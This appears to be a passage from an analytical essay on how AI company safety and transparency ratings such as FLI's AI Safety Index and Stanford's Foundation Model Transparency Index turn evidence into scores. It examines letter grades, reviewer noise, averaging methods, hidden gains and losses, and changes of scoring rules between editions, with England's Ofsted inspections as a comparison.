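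In 1972, Connor studied tests for a trend across groups formed from a continuous measurement. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping*, point out that the efficiency of these tests is given by the formula Cox had found. In large samples, a researcher who splits a normally distributed measurement into two groups therefore needs about 157 observations to detect a trend as reliably as with 100 ungrouped ones.

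The figures depend on how the data are distributed. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, used simulations to compare the top and bottom groups of a measurement. For a bell curve, the efficiency was 63 per cent with two groups and 81 per cent with three. For values spread evenly over a range, it was 75 per cent with two groups and 89 per cent with three.

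By this measure, FLI's letter grades distinguish companies very well. The nine companies in the 2026 edition received five different grades. Replacing each company's score with the average for its grade keeps over 98 per cent of the variance between companies. The letters create a few ties, such as between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but otherwise preserve the order.

Letter grades work much less well for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies, because changes over time are much smaller than differences between companies. The 2026 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, more than twice the width of a typical grade, so a rounding error of 0.1 hardly matters when comparing companies. But the scores of the three leading companies changed by only 0.01 to 0.07 points between the two editions, so the same error is larger than the changes themselves. Cox's percentages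 describe how well groups preserve differences within a whole population, and a scale that preserves 98 per cent of those differences can still miss nearly all of one company's change over time.

### Counting companies above a boundary

Letter grades also cause trouble when readers use them to judge the whole industry, for example by counting the companies that got at least a C. American schools had the same problem under the No Child Left Behind Act, when states judged them largely by the percentage of pupils whose test scores counted as "proficient". Ho (2008), in *The problem with "proficiency"*, argued that this percentage gives a partial and often distorted picture of how test scores have changed.

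In *Why We Shouldn’t Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement*, Eduwonkette (2008) reported that the average score in New York State's English test was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, but the share of proficient pupils rose from 68 to 71 per cent. The average score rose by 2 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations, in each of grades 3, 5 and 8, yet the share of proficient pupils rose by widely different amounts.

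When scores improve, the change in the share of pupils who pass depends on how many were just below the pass mark. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.05 standard deviations. If the pass mark is at the average, where scores are most concentrated, the share who pass rises by 2 percentage points. If it is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the share rises by only 0.7 points. The same progress looks about three times as large with the lower pass mark.

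The choice of boundary matters just as much for AI companies. Among the eight companies in both of FLI's latest editions, the number with at least a D fell from seven to four, which looks like a sharp decline, but the number with at least a C stayed at three. The eight companies' average score fell by 0.16 points, mostly because of xAI and DeepSeek. Someone could make the industry look better or worse just by choosing a different boundary.

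### The case for letters

Letter grades also have advantages. Giving both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- in 2026 avoids a meaningless distinction of 0.01 points. Many people know roughly what a C+ means but not what a score of 2.31 means.

Researchers in other fields group their data for similar reasons. Turner, Dobson and Pocock surveyed 58 medical articles for *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* (2010) and found that 50 had grouped a continuous risk factor into categories. They strongly advise against using only two categories, which they compare to throwing away a third of the data. But they defend grouping in general, partly because people without statistical training may find the results easier to understand. Gelman and Park likewise recommend their own simplified comparisons as a supplement to the full analysis when writing for the general public.

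Changes of 0.03 or 0.07 may be noise, in which case readers lose nothing when a letter grade hides them. That depends on how much FLI's reviewers disagree. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so any estimate of their disagreement has to start from an assumption.

Suppose that reviewers' grades for the same company and domain have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, somewhat more than one letter step. Suppose also that all seven reviewers grade all six domains and that their errors are independent. The overall score is then an average of 42 grades, and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 0.5/√42, or 0.077. A change between two editions contains the errors of both scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.11. (The winter panel had eight members, but including the eighth makes no difference to the rounded figure.)

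Both changes are smaller than this. Noise alone would move a company's score by at least 0.03 points in 78 per cent of comparisons and by at least 0.07 points in 52 per cent. A change of 0.07 would be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level only if the standard deviation among reviewers were no more than about 0.16 points. The letters are at least 0.3 points apart, so nearly all reviewers would have to choose between the same two neighbouring letters every time.

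The true error may well be larger than 0.11. According to the Future of Life Institute, not every reviewer grades every domain. With three grades per domain, the minimum in winter 2025, the standard error of a change would be 0.17. A reviewer's errors may also be correlated across domains. If each reviewer is equally harsh in every domain, grading six domains does not reduce the error, and the standard error with seven reviewers rises to 0.27.

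The error could also be smaller, because six reviewers served on both panels. If one of them is consistently harsh, that lowers both scores and has little effect on the change between them. But consistent differences between reviewers do matter when the panel's membership changes, as it did between these editions.

Such differences can be large even among experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which three experts rated language models' responses in mental health safety tests. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was below 0.40 on every factor, where 1 is perfect, and even the average of all three experts' ratings had a reliability below 0.60. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. They had different views on what an AI system should do in these conversations, so when one gave a high rating, the others tended to give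 low ones. If FLI's reviewers disagree for similar reasons, replacing one of them could shift a company's score even if everyone grades carefully.

Changes of 0.03 and 0.07 are too small to interpret, but letter grades don't reliably hide changes of this size, as OpenAI's arrow shows. Letters hide noise when a score is in the middle of a grade and exaggerate it when the score is close to a boundary.

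In 2026, all three leading companies were close to a grade boundary. Anthropic was 0.04 points below a B-, OpenAI 0.02 below a C+ and Google DeepMind 0.01 above a C-. If the published scores were exactly right and a new panel of seven graded the same evidence, with the standard error of 0.077 given above, the chance of a different letter would be about 30 per cent for Anthropic, 40 per cent for OpenAI and 45 per cent for Google DeepMind.

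### A score with a range

A rater can avoid both problems by publishing the score with a range showing its uncertainty. Under the favourable assumptions above, a 95 per cent range extends 0.15 points either side of a score and 0.21 points either side of a change. OpenAI's score in 2026 would be 2.28, with a range from 2.13 to 2.43. This range includes both a C and a C+, so readers would know not to make much of the difference between them. Without the range, they wouldn't know this, and the score's two decimal places would suggest more precision than the panel can provide.

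Ranges are even more useful for changes. OpenAI and DeepSeek got the same downward arrow in 2026. With ranges, OpenAI's change would be −0.03 (range −0.24 to +0.18) and DeepSeek's −0.55 (range −0.76 to −0.34). OpenAI's score may have gone up or down, but DeepSeek's fell by more than reviewer noise can easily explain. Even with the larger standard error of 0.27, DeepSeek's range would be just below zero. Meta's gain of 0.22 is borderline, because its range barely excludes zero under the favourable assumptions and clearly includes it under the others.

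These ranges cover only disagreement among reviewers, not the scheme effect, so a range that excludes zero doesn't prove that a company's safety practices changed. They also rest on an assumed spread of 0.5 points. FLI has every reviewer's grades and could publish the actual spread for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

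## What is lost when many indicators become one score

Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 in winter 2025 to 2.66 in summer 2026, but all six of its domain grades changed. The winter grades in the table are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and each letter in the table has the value of its lower boundary.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in letter value |
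|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ | −0.7 |
| Current Harms | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ | +0.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B- | B | +0.3 |
| Information Sharing | A- | B+ | −0.4 |

Four gains and two losses almost cancelled out when the six domain scores were averaged. FLI publishes the overall score to two decimals, but adding more wouldn't show which domains changed, because many different sets of six scores have the same average.

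The letter grades give only a range for each of the two losses. A fall from B to C+ takes between 0.3 and 1.0 points off a domain score, and a fall from A- to B+ takes off at most 0.7. Together, the two falls lowered Anthropic's overall score by between 0.05 and 0.28 points. Since that score fell by only 0.01, the other four domains must have offset most of the loss.

Domain grades also show readers where to look for an explanation. Risk Assessment grades fell for six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, although the domain kept the same six indicators. The companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Someone who sees only Anthropic's overall score has no reason to consider either explanation.

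### The choice of average

An arithmetic mean allows compensation, which means a company can offset failure in one domain with strength in another. If six domains count equally, a point gained in one offsets a point lost in any other.

Letting high scores offset low ones also makes very different companies look alike. In Stanford CRFM's first transparency index, from 2023, OpenAI and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, both averaged 47 per cent across 13 areas. OpenAI met 60 per cent of the indicators on how developers reduce their models' risks, while Stability AI met none. Stability AI met 57 per cent of the indicators on computing resources, while OpenAI met 14 per cent.

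Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and advise against a single overall grade. They give the example of a framework with an F on credibility (whether following it would keep risks acceptable), an F on robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty) and an A on everything else. They would not consider this framework praiseworthy, but if an A is worth 5 points and an F none, its average is 3.6, between a C and a B.

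Other ways of combining scores allow less compensation. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A minimum rule uses only the lowest score. The three methods can disagree about whether a company improved, as with this invented company:

| | First edition | Second edition | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 2.0 | 4.0 | Up |
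| Domain B | 2.0 | 1.0 | Down |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | Up |
| Geometric mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | Unchanged |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 1.0 | Down |

In the arithmetic mean, a two-point gain in one score outweighs a one-point loss in the other, but the geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so doubling one score exactly offsets halving the other. If Domain A had reached only 3.5, the arithmetic mean would still have risen, to 2.25, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 1.87.

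The choice also affects real companies' scores. Existential Safety was the weakest domain for both Anthropic and OpenAI in winter 2025 and summer 2026, and both companies' grades in it rose from D to D+. Their overall scores would therefore have risen under a minimum rule, but they fell slightly under FLI's arithmetic mean.

The best rule depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Good transparency doesn't make up for missing safeguards, and testing for dangerous capabilities achieves little if the company ignores the results. This favours a geometric mean or a minimum rule, but both have practical drawbacks. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Under a minimum rule, progress outside the weakest domain doesn't raise the score, and the score is noisier because it relies on one domain. Under the favourable assumptions about reviewers used above, the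 standard error of a domain score is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the overall score.

Alaga and colleagues recognise that readers may average the grades anyway, so they suggest a possible formula that multiplies the scores for a framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it and outside assurance, each with its own weight. An F on both credibility and robustness would then bring the total to zero if an F is worth nothing. However, the weights wouldn't work as intended, because in a product they multiply every framework's total by the same constant and leave the ranking unchanged. To make one category count more, a rater would have to use the weights as exponents.

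A rater can also keep the arithmetic mean and treat serious failures separately. The Global Index on Responsible AI multiplies a country's score by 0.96 if its government uses one AI system that poses unacceptable risks, by 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more, so a fifth system adds no further penalty. Adeleke and colleagues designed this penalty so that good performance elsewhere would not fully offset misuse. Offsetting is harder but still possible, since a country that loses 10 per cent can recover by raising its other scores by 11 per cent.

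A red line is a failure that no other result can offset. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the invented example of a law firm testing an AI research assistant. The firm won't approve the assistant for a type of request if an untraceable citation survives a lawyer's review, however good the rest of the assistant's work is. A safety rating could list any red lines a company has crossed next to the company's score.

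### Reporting gains and losses separately

Reynolds also describes how to reveal cancellation by splitting the average change into an average gain and an average loss. The average gain is the sum of all improvements divided by the total number of indicators, including those that didn't improve. The average loss is calculated the same way from the declines. The gain minus the loss is the net change, and the gain plus the loss is the total movement.

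In this invented example, a company has five equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Indicator | First edition | Second edition | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Bug bounty | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Security | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

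The net change is 0 and the total movement is 2.0. A rater could report this as "unchanged at 6.0 (gains 1.0, losses 1.0)" and name whistleblower protection as the largest loss. If the indicators have unequal weights, the rater has to multiply each gain or loss by its indicator's share of the total weight before adding them up.

In practice, net change can be much smaller than total movement. Reynolds cites data on how AI models' benchmark results change when researchers add irrelevant text to the questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median total movement was 0.0678, about ten times as large. He cautions that the 32 results are not independent, because the pairings share questions and related models.

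The same calculation for FLI's index has to use letter values, so the gains minus the losses don't exactly equal the published change.

| Company | Average gain | Average loss | Total movement | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.37 | +0.22 |
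| Z.ai | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.55 |

Anthropic's domain grades moved about as much as xAI's, but Anthropic's overall score hardly changed because its gains and losses nearly balanced. xAI's overall score fell by half a point because none of its grades rose to offset those that fell.

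Noise in reviewers' scores also adds to the total movement, although it partly cancels in a net change. Under the favourable assumptions above, noise alone would produce a total movement of about 0.21, or about 0.33 with only three reviewers per domain. Google DeepMind's 0.17 is therefore less than noise alone would produce, and Anthropic's 0.42 is less dramatic than it looks. A rater who publishes gains and losses should also publish how much movement to expect from noise.

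Picking out the largest loss makes the problem worse, because the domain that appears to have fallen furthest is often one where errors exaggerated the fall. Reynolds suggests using half of the repeated trials to find the largest losses and the other half to measure them. FLI could split its reviewers' grades in a similar way, but with a panel of seven, each half would contain few grades.

Gains and losses don't show failures that persist. In one of Reynolds's constructed cases, ten of 100 test items carry a high risk of harm both before and after a change in conditions. The gain and the loss are both zero, although the ten items are still high-risk. Similarly, five companies got an F in Existential Safety in both of FLI's latest editions, which adds nothing to either column of the table. Readers therefore need the current domain scores as well as the changes.

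### When one score is enough

A single score loses little when the indicators rise and fall together. If every domain falls by 0.3 points, the average does too, and readers who see only the average won't miss an improvement in any domain.

One score is also enough when the question is about the weighted sum itself. If a company and its insurer have agreed to set a premium by the overall score, they need only that score to calculate the premium. Someone who wants to know how many of the transparency index's 100 indicators a company met in 2023 doesn't need to know which ones it met.

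Three tests help show whether a single score is a fair summary. An analyst can calculate the correlations among indicators, change the weights to see whether the result holds, and leave out one indicator at a time to see whether the result depends on any single one. Adeleke and colleagues report all three tests in an annex to the methodology of their 2026 index, which ranks 135 countries. They also describe an independent audit that used an adapted tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

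The auditors looked for indicators that correlate positively but not so strongly that they duplicate each other. Two correlations fell below the suggested minimum of 0.30: low-carbon energy with the rule of law (0.14), and civil society accountability with public service delivery (0.23). Fairness and non-discrimination correlated at 0.93 with its dimension, which makes it somewhat redundant. The index team could have reduced its weight but kept equal weights for simplicity.

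The auditors also compared 47 ways of ranking the countries. Forty-two came from combining seven methods of putting indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights and two kinds of average. The other five used ranks or compared countries in pairs. Even across the methods with linear scaling, only 65 per cent of countries moved by ten places or fewer. The top and bottom of the ranking were stable, but the middle was less so. Norway stayed first, while China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, from 48th to 79th.

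These published ranges come only from models that use the arithmetic mean, after discarding each country's highest and lowest rank, so they don't show how much the ranking depends on that choice of mean. Switching to a geometric mean changed the ranking more than any other modelling choice, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores. This was true even though the auditors softened the effect by adding 50 points to each pillar score before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. Adeleke and colleagues defend the arithmetic mean as suited to a field where many policies are still new, which is reasonable.

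Leaving out single indicators had much less effect. Removing the low-carbon energy indicator shifted countries by a combined 34 places, cultural and linguistic diversity by 30, and access to redress by 24. If these totals cover all 135 countries, the largest is an average of a quarter of a place per country. The audit concluded that the index is reliable, although the middle ranks are sensitive to the weights and the type of average used.

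These tests concern the ranking in one edition. For a trend, they need to be applied to the changes between editions, because companies that score better on one indicator can also score better on another without improving on both. Among the eight companies in both FLI editions, the letter values for Risk Assessment and Current Harms had a correlation of 0.5 in 2026, but the changes in the two domains since the winter had a correlation of −0.6. The changes in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.7. Eight companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

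Without Risk Assessment, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by more than 0.03 points, whatever the exact scores behind the letter grades, but if Governance were left out instead, it would have fallen by an amount that can't be calculated from the letters. Whether the score rises or falls therefore depends on which domains FLI includes, so we can't judge from the overall score alone whether Anthropic improved.

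### England's school inspections

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, used to give each school a single overall grade. The government dropped these grades in September 2024, and inspectors began using new report cards in November 2025.

The UK government's *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform* called single headline grades "low information for parents and high stakes for schools". The decision to scrap them followed the death of the headteacher Ruth Perry. A coroner's inquest found that an inspection had contributed to her death. Oliver (2026), Ofsted's chief inspector, gave another reason in *Sir Martyn Oliver's speech at the Sixth Form Colleges Association*. He said that the overall judgement could obscure as much as it revealed, for example when problems elsewhere hid excellent work on inclusion.

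The government also cited public opinion. According to Tes' *DfE scraps Ofsted single-word school inspection grades*, 38 per cent of parents and 29 per cent of professionals supported single-word judgements in an Ofsted consultation. The UK government added that 77 per cent of parents supported report cards. These figures measure preference, and the announcement cites no study that compared how well parents understood a school with and without the headline grade.

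At first, the reform removed the overall grade without adding others, so in the 2024/25 school year parents saw four grades in existing categories, such as quality of education and leadership. The later report cards use a five-point scale and cover more areas. In a survey that Ofsted published, 81 per cent of inspected schools, nurseries and colleges said that their report card accurately described what it is like to be a learner there. The survey didn't cover parents, and the published results don't compare the report cards with the old grades.

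Separate grades make some patterns easier to find. Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted admits ‘relationship’ between disadvantage and ‘achievement’ judgment*, reported on the first 921 school inspections under the new system. Among schools with an above-average share of pupils eligible for free meals, 43 per cent fell below the expected standard for achievement, compared with 16 per cent of those with a below-average share. An overall grade would have combined achievement with areas where the gap may differ.

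Critics object that separate grades can be hard to reconcile. In *Our game of guess the Ofsted grade was more baffling*, Lyons, a former inspector, describes a school with strong achievement whose curriculum and teaching were only at the expected standard. He argues that without an overall judgement, nothing explains how the grades fit together. A written explanation could do this without an overall judgement, but inspectors would have to write it.

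Cancellation and compensation can also reappear within a single area. Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted publishes first school report cards*, quotes a head who complained that her school's good behaviour did not show in its grade because Ofsted grades behaviour together with attendance, which needed attention. Inspectors now apply something close to a minimum rule within each area. Rigby, in *What we learned from four Ofsted report card inspections*, reports that schools have received the grade below "strong" after missing only one of its requirements. This prevents compensation, but a school that narrowly misses "strong" gets the same grade as one that barely meets the expected standard.

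Some decisions still need a single overall judgement. The UK government intervenes in the schools with the most serious problems, so Ofsted has to identify those it would previously have graded inadequate. Readers also want an overall verdict, and Scott notes in *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement* that a quick calculation from the separate grades usually shows whether they are good or bad on balance. Readers who do this are likely to weight every area equally, as Alaga and colleagues predicted for AI safety frameworks, even if some areas matter more.

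## Scoring both editions by the same rules

Scores for each domain or indicator show where a company's rating moved, but the movement can still reflect both what the company did and what the rater changed. An analyst can separate the two by scoring both editions with the same rules.

### Splitting a published change

In an invented example, a rating has ten indicators and a company meets six of them, so it scores 6. The rater then drops two indicators the company met, adds two it does not meet, and tightens one of the other four it met, so that the company no longer passes. Under the new rules, the company's first-edition evidence would earn 3 points. By the second edition, the company meets one more of the indicators the rater kept, so it scores 4.

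| | First edition's evidence | Second edition's evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| New rules | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Scheme effect | −3 | −3 | |

The rater publishes only the 6 and the 4, so readers see a loss of two points. Under either set of rules, however, the company gained one. The scheme effect hides this gain, and two equations show how:

- Published change = change under the new rules + scheme effect on the first edition's evidence
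- Published change = change under the old rules + scheme effect on the second edition's evidence

In the example, both equations read −2 = 1 − 3. The published change is 4 − 6, and adding and subtracting the same score does not alter it, so the equations hold for any numbers. Using the 3 from the table gives (4 − 3) + (3 − 6), and using the 7 gives (7 − 6) + (4 − 7). The change under one set of rules still contains noise, so it is only an estimate of the real change.

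The old and new rules do not always show the same gain. If the company had also met one of the two added indicators by the second edition, its score would have risen from 3 to 5 under the new rules but only from 6 to 7 under the old ones. Both results are correct, since the old rules give no credit for the added indicator. One score can even rise while the other falls, if a company drops a practice that only the old rules reward and adopts one that only the new rules reward. An analyst should then report both changes and name the indicators responsible. If there is room for only one figure, the change under the new rules is usually the better choice because the next edition will probably use them too.

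### Three ways to hold the rules constant

The easiest method is to compare only the matched indicators, which requires no data beyond their published scores. In the example, seven indicators stayed the same, and the company met three of them in the first edition and four in the second. This comparison shows the right direction of change but on a different scale, because one indicator is worth 14 percentage points in a set of seven and 10 in a set of ten. The analyst should report the gain as a change on seven indicators and not add it to the old overall score.

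Matched indicators are rarely a fair sample of either edition. A rater may keep easy indicators that most companies already meet, which leaves little room to improve. It may also keep outdated ones while companies put their effort into newer problems. An indicator's definition can change even if its name doesn't. The evidence can also change under the same definition, as with Anthropic's score for protecting employees who go to the press.

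Re-scoring the old evidence by the new rules avoids the problem of selection, because it covers the whole new scheme. It requires the old evidence, the new scoring guide and reviewers with time to apply it. The evidence is often the hardest of these to obtain, since companies delete and rewrite web pages, but raters can save copies. Researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI, for example, archive the web pages they cite and keep documents in a central repository, according to Adeleke and colleagues.

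Even a complete archive has gaps where the new rules cover something that nobody looked for at the time. A range of possible scores represents these gaps more honestly than a zero, which can make the company's first-edition result look worse than it was and its progress look better. Suppose that in the example nobody collected first-edition evidence on the two added indicators. The company's first score under the new rules could then be anything from 3 to 5, and its change anything from +1 to −1, so readers couldn't tell whether it had improved even though only two of the ten answers were missing.

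Reviewers who re-score old evidence also know what happened later. A safety policy that looked adequate in the spring may look careless to someone who has since read about a lawsuit. Removing dates and mixing files from both editions help a little, but reviewers who follow the industry will recognise many of the documents.

Re-scoring in both directions means also applying the old rules to the new evidence. This shows whether the company's gain depends on which rules are used, and whether the change of scheme shifts scores by a similar amount on both sets of evidence. The rater needs the old scoring guide, people who remember how reviewers applied it, and fresh evidence on indicators that the new scheme has dropped. Some old indicators can't be scored again, such as the one-off adversarial tests in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition. Reviewers who are used to a stricter standard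 may also apply the old one too strictly.

Re-scoring can take more work than producing the new edition. Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index required scores for 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. Nine of its companies also appeared in 2024, and 91 of its 100 indicators had changed, so re-scoring those companies in both directions would take about 1,600 further scores. A rater could re-score a random sample of indicators instead and accept more noise. If too little evidence survives even for that, an analyst may have to estimate a statistical conversion between the two scales.

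### Same indicators, different evidence

Stanford CRFM used the same 100 indicators, and the same standard for meeting each one, in the first two editions of its Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains how the evidence changed between editions. In 2023, Stanford CRFM counted only what its researchers could find in material companies had made public by 15 September. In 2024, it asked each company to submit a report on all 100 indicators, which could include information that companies had not previously released. Stanford CRFM then published the reports.

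Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44. This is close to re-scoring the 2024 edition by the 2023 evidence rule, and it cuts the rise from 21 points to 7.

Some of those 7 points may not reflect greater openness either. A company knows its own documents better than an outsider does, so the reports probably pointed to public material that a search would have missed. The list of companies also changed, but this had little effect this time, since the average for the eight developers in both editions rose from 39 to 58, almost as much as the overall average.

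The scores of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, show how much the reports could matter. Stanford CRFM assessed it on the same model, Jurassic-2, against the same indicators in both editions, and its score rose from 25 to 75. New information accounted for roughly half of its 2024 points. Stanford CRFM also assessed OpenAI and Meta on the same models as before, but OpenAI gained only 1 point and Meta 6.

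Companies did disclose more, but the extra points do not show that they had become more willing to publish without being asked. Scores on data labour, the human work of producing training data, rose from 17 to 50 per cent partly because three developers stated that they used no such labour from outside their own organisations. Without those three, the 2024 figure is 36 per cent. A developer can earn these points by adding a sentence to its report, without changing how it treats workers.

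### The 2025 rewrite

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 9 of the third edition's 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging older indicators, and 55 are new.

Some revisions made points harder to earn. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The standard for a reproducible evaluation had been unclear, but now a company had to publish its code and prompts to get credit.

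Other revisions made points easier to earn. Companies had disclosed nothing on several subjects, so the team asked for the five largest data sources rather than all of them. It also began awarding a point to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names the supplier that has it. This helps developers that rent computers from a cloud provider and don't know how much energy their training used.

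The remaining revisions added new subjects. Wan and colleagues added indicators on synthetic data, the protocols that AI agents use and commitments to governments, because the 2023 list predated much of this. They also asked for an organisation chart and a roadmap of future models, to learn more about the companies themselves. These are sensible reasons to revise an index, but they don't show whether the new list is harder to score well on overall.

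The average score fell from 58 to 41, and 11 of those 17 points come from a change in which companies were rated. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 63 points, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 22. The nine companies rated in both editions lost 6 points on average.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
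| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Stanford CRFM |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | Not rated | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | Not rated | 55 | 18 | −37 | Stanford CRFM |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | Not rated | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
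| Average of the nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in this table reproduce the published average of 40.69.)

A footnote in the paper lists six companies whose scores fell by an average of 15.5 points. That figure shouldn't be used for the whole group, because the footnote leaves out IBM and Writer (which sells models to businesses), whose scores rose, and AI21 Labs, whose score fell by less. The average fall across all nine companies is well under half as large.

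The evidence also changed again. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 Stanford CRFM compiled the reports for Anthropic and Mistral from public sources. Across the whole 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the non-public information that companies include in their reports.

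They also suspect that companies which decline to write a report are less open in general, and they test this with six indicators that depend on things that are public by nature, such as open model weights or a change log. A researcher should find the evidence for these as easily as the company can. Companies with their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average and the others met 3.5, a much narrower gap than the one in total scores.

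The remaining seven companies wrote reports in both years, and their average fell by 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. Most of the 17-point drop therefore disappears when the companies and the type of report are held constant. Even this small fall depends heavily on two companies. Without IBM, the average change for the other six would be −7.3, and without Meta it would be +2.7. The seven also may not represent the industry, since they are the companies that still agreed to take part.

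The averages also hide how differently the companies' scores changed. IBM and Meta were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. A uniformly harder list cannot produce such a gap, but a list that suits one company better than another could contribute to it. A company's score can also change because a different product was reviewed. Mistral's flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Part of Mistral's 37-point fall therefore reflects the change of product. That is a real change in how the company released its main model, but it is not much evidence about its older ones.

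### Compute, capabilities and impact

The nine unchanged indicators allow the strictest comparison. Using them, Wan and colleagues found several cases in which a company had stopped disclosing information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its newer model it gave the type of chip and the total hours, but not the number of chips.

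These examples are good evidence that transparency declined in particular places, but a list of regressions can't show the balance of gains and losses. The index also publishes each company's results by subject, which allows a broader comparison. The table below gives the points the nine matched companies earned out of all those available to them.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | Main change in the indicators |
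|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 28 of 63 (44%) | 24 of 81 (30%) | Adds compute used for research, water use and internal allocation |
| Capabilities | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 36 (44%) | Sets stricter standards and adds overlap between training and test data |
| Impact | 9 of 63 (14%) | 24 of 63 (38%) | Keeps one indicator and replaces the rest |

Six compute indicators appear in similar form in both editions: amount of computation, training duration, hardware, hardware owner or provider, energy use and carbon emissions. Nine companies could together earn up to 54 points on them.

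The published totals limit how many points the companies can have earned on the six counterparts. In 2024, the nine companies earned 28 points on all seven compute indicators. At most seven of those were for the indicator on wider environmental impact, because Amazon earned no compute points and OpenAI's only one was for its provider. That leaves at least 21 points on the six counterparts. In 2025, the group earned 24 compute points. IBM and Writer earned every compute point available to them, including three each for the new indicators, so the group earned at most 18 points on the six counterparts.

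The companies therefore disclosed less about compute, even on the questions that carried over. The same limits of 21 and 18 apply without Anthropic and Mistral, so the fall is not simply the result of Stanford CRFM writing those two companies' reports. The new credit for naming a supplier would also raise scores, not lower them. The 2025 indicators do distinguish more clearly between the final training run and earlier experiments, but OpenAI and AI21 Labs also withdrew disclosures, which suggests that the change in wording does not explain the whole fall.

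The capabilities score fell much further, but its fall is weaker evidence about the companies. All nine published evaluations of their models' capabilities in 2025. Five listed the capabilities they had optimised for, two published the code and prompts needed to repeat their evaluations, and none disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. Most of the lost points come from the last two requirements. Under the old standards, many of the same disclosures would probably have earned a point.

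The gain in impact scores is just as hard to credit to the companies. In 2024, no company met the indicators on affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geographic statistics. Wan and colleagues replaced most of the impact indicators with questions about products, users and customers, which are easier to answer. The new questions did not help every company, though, since IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned 14 of the 15 extra points.

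The 6-point drop among matched companies combines all three changes. An analyst can use Stanford CRFM's results for each indicator to replace the limits for compute with exact counts.

### What re-scoring the FMTI would take

The FMTI is a good candidate for re-scoring because the 2024 reports are still available. Reviewers could read AI21 Labs' 2024 answer about capabilities, for example, and judge it by the 2025 standard. They could do this for the 36 indicators that derive from older ones and reuse the existing scores for the 9 unchanged indicators.

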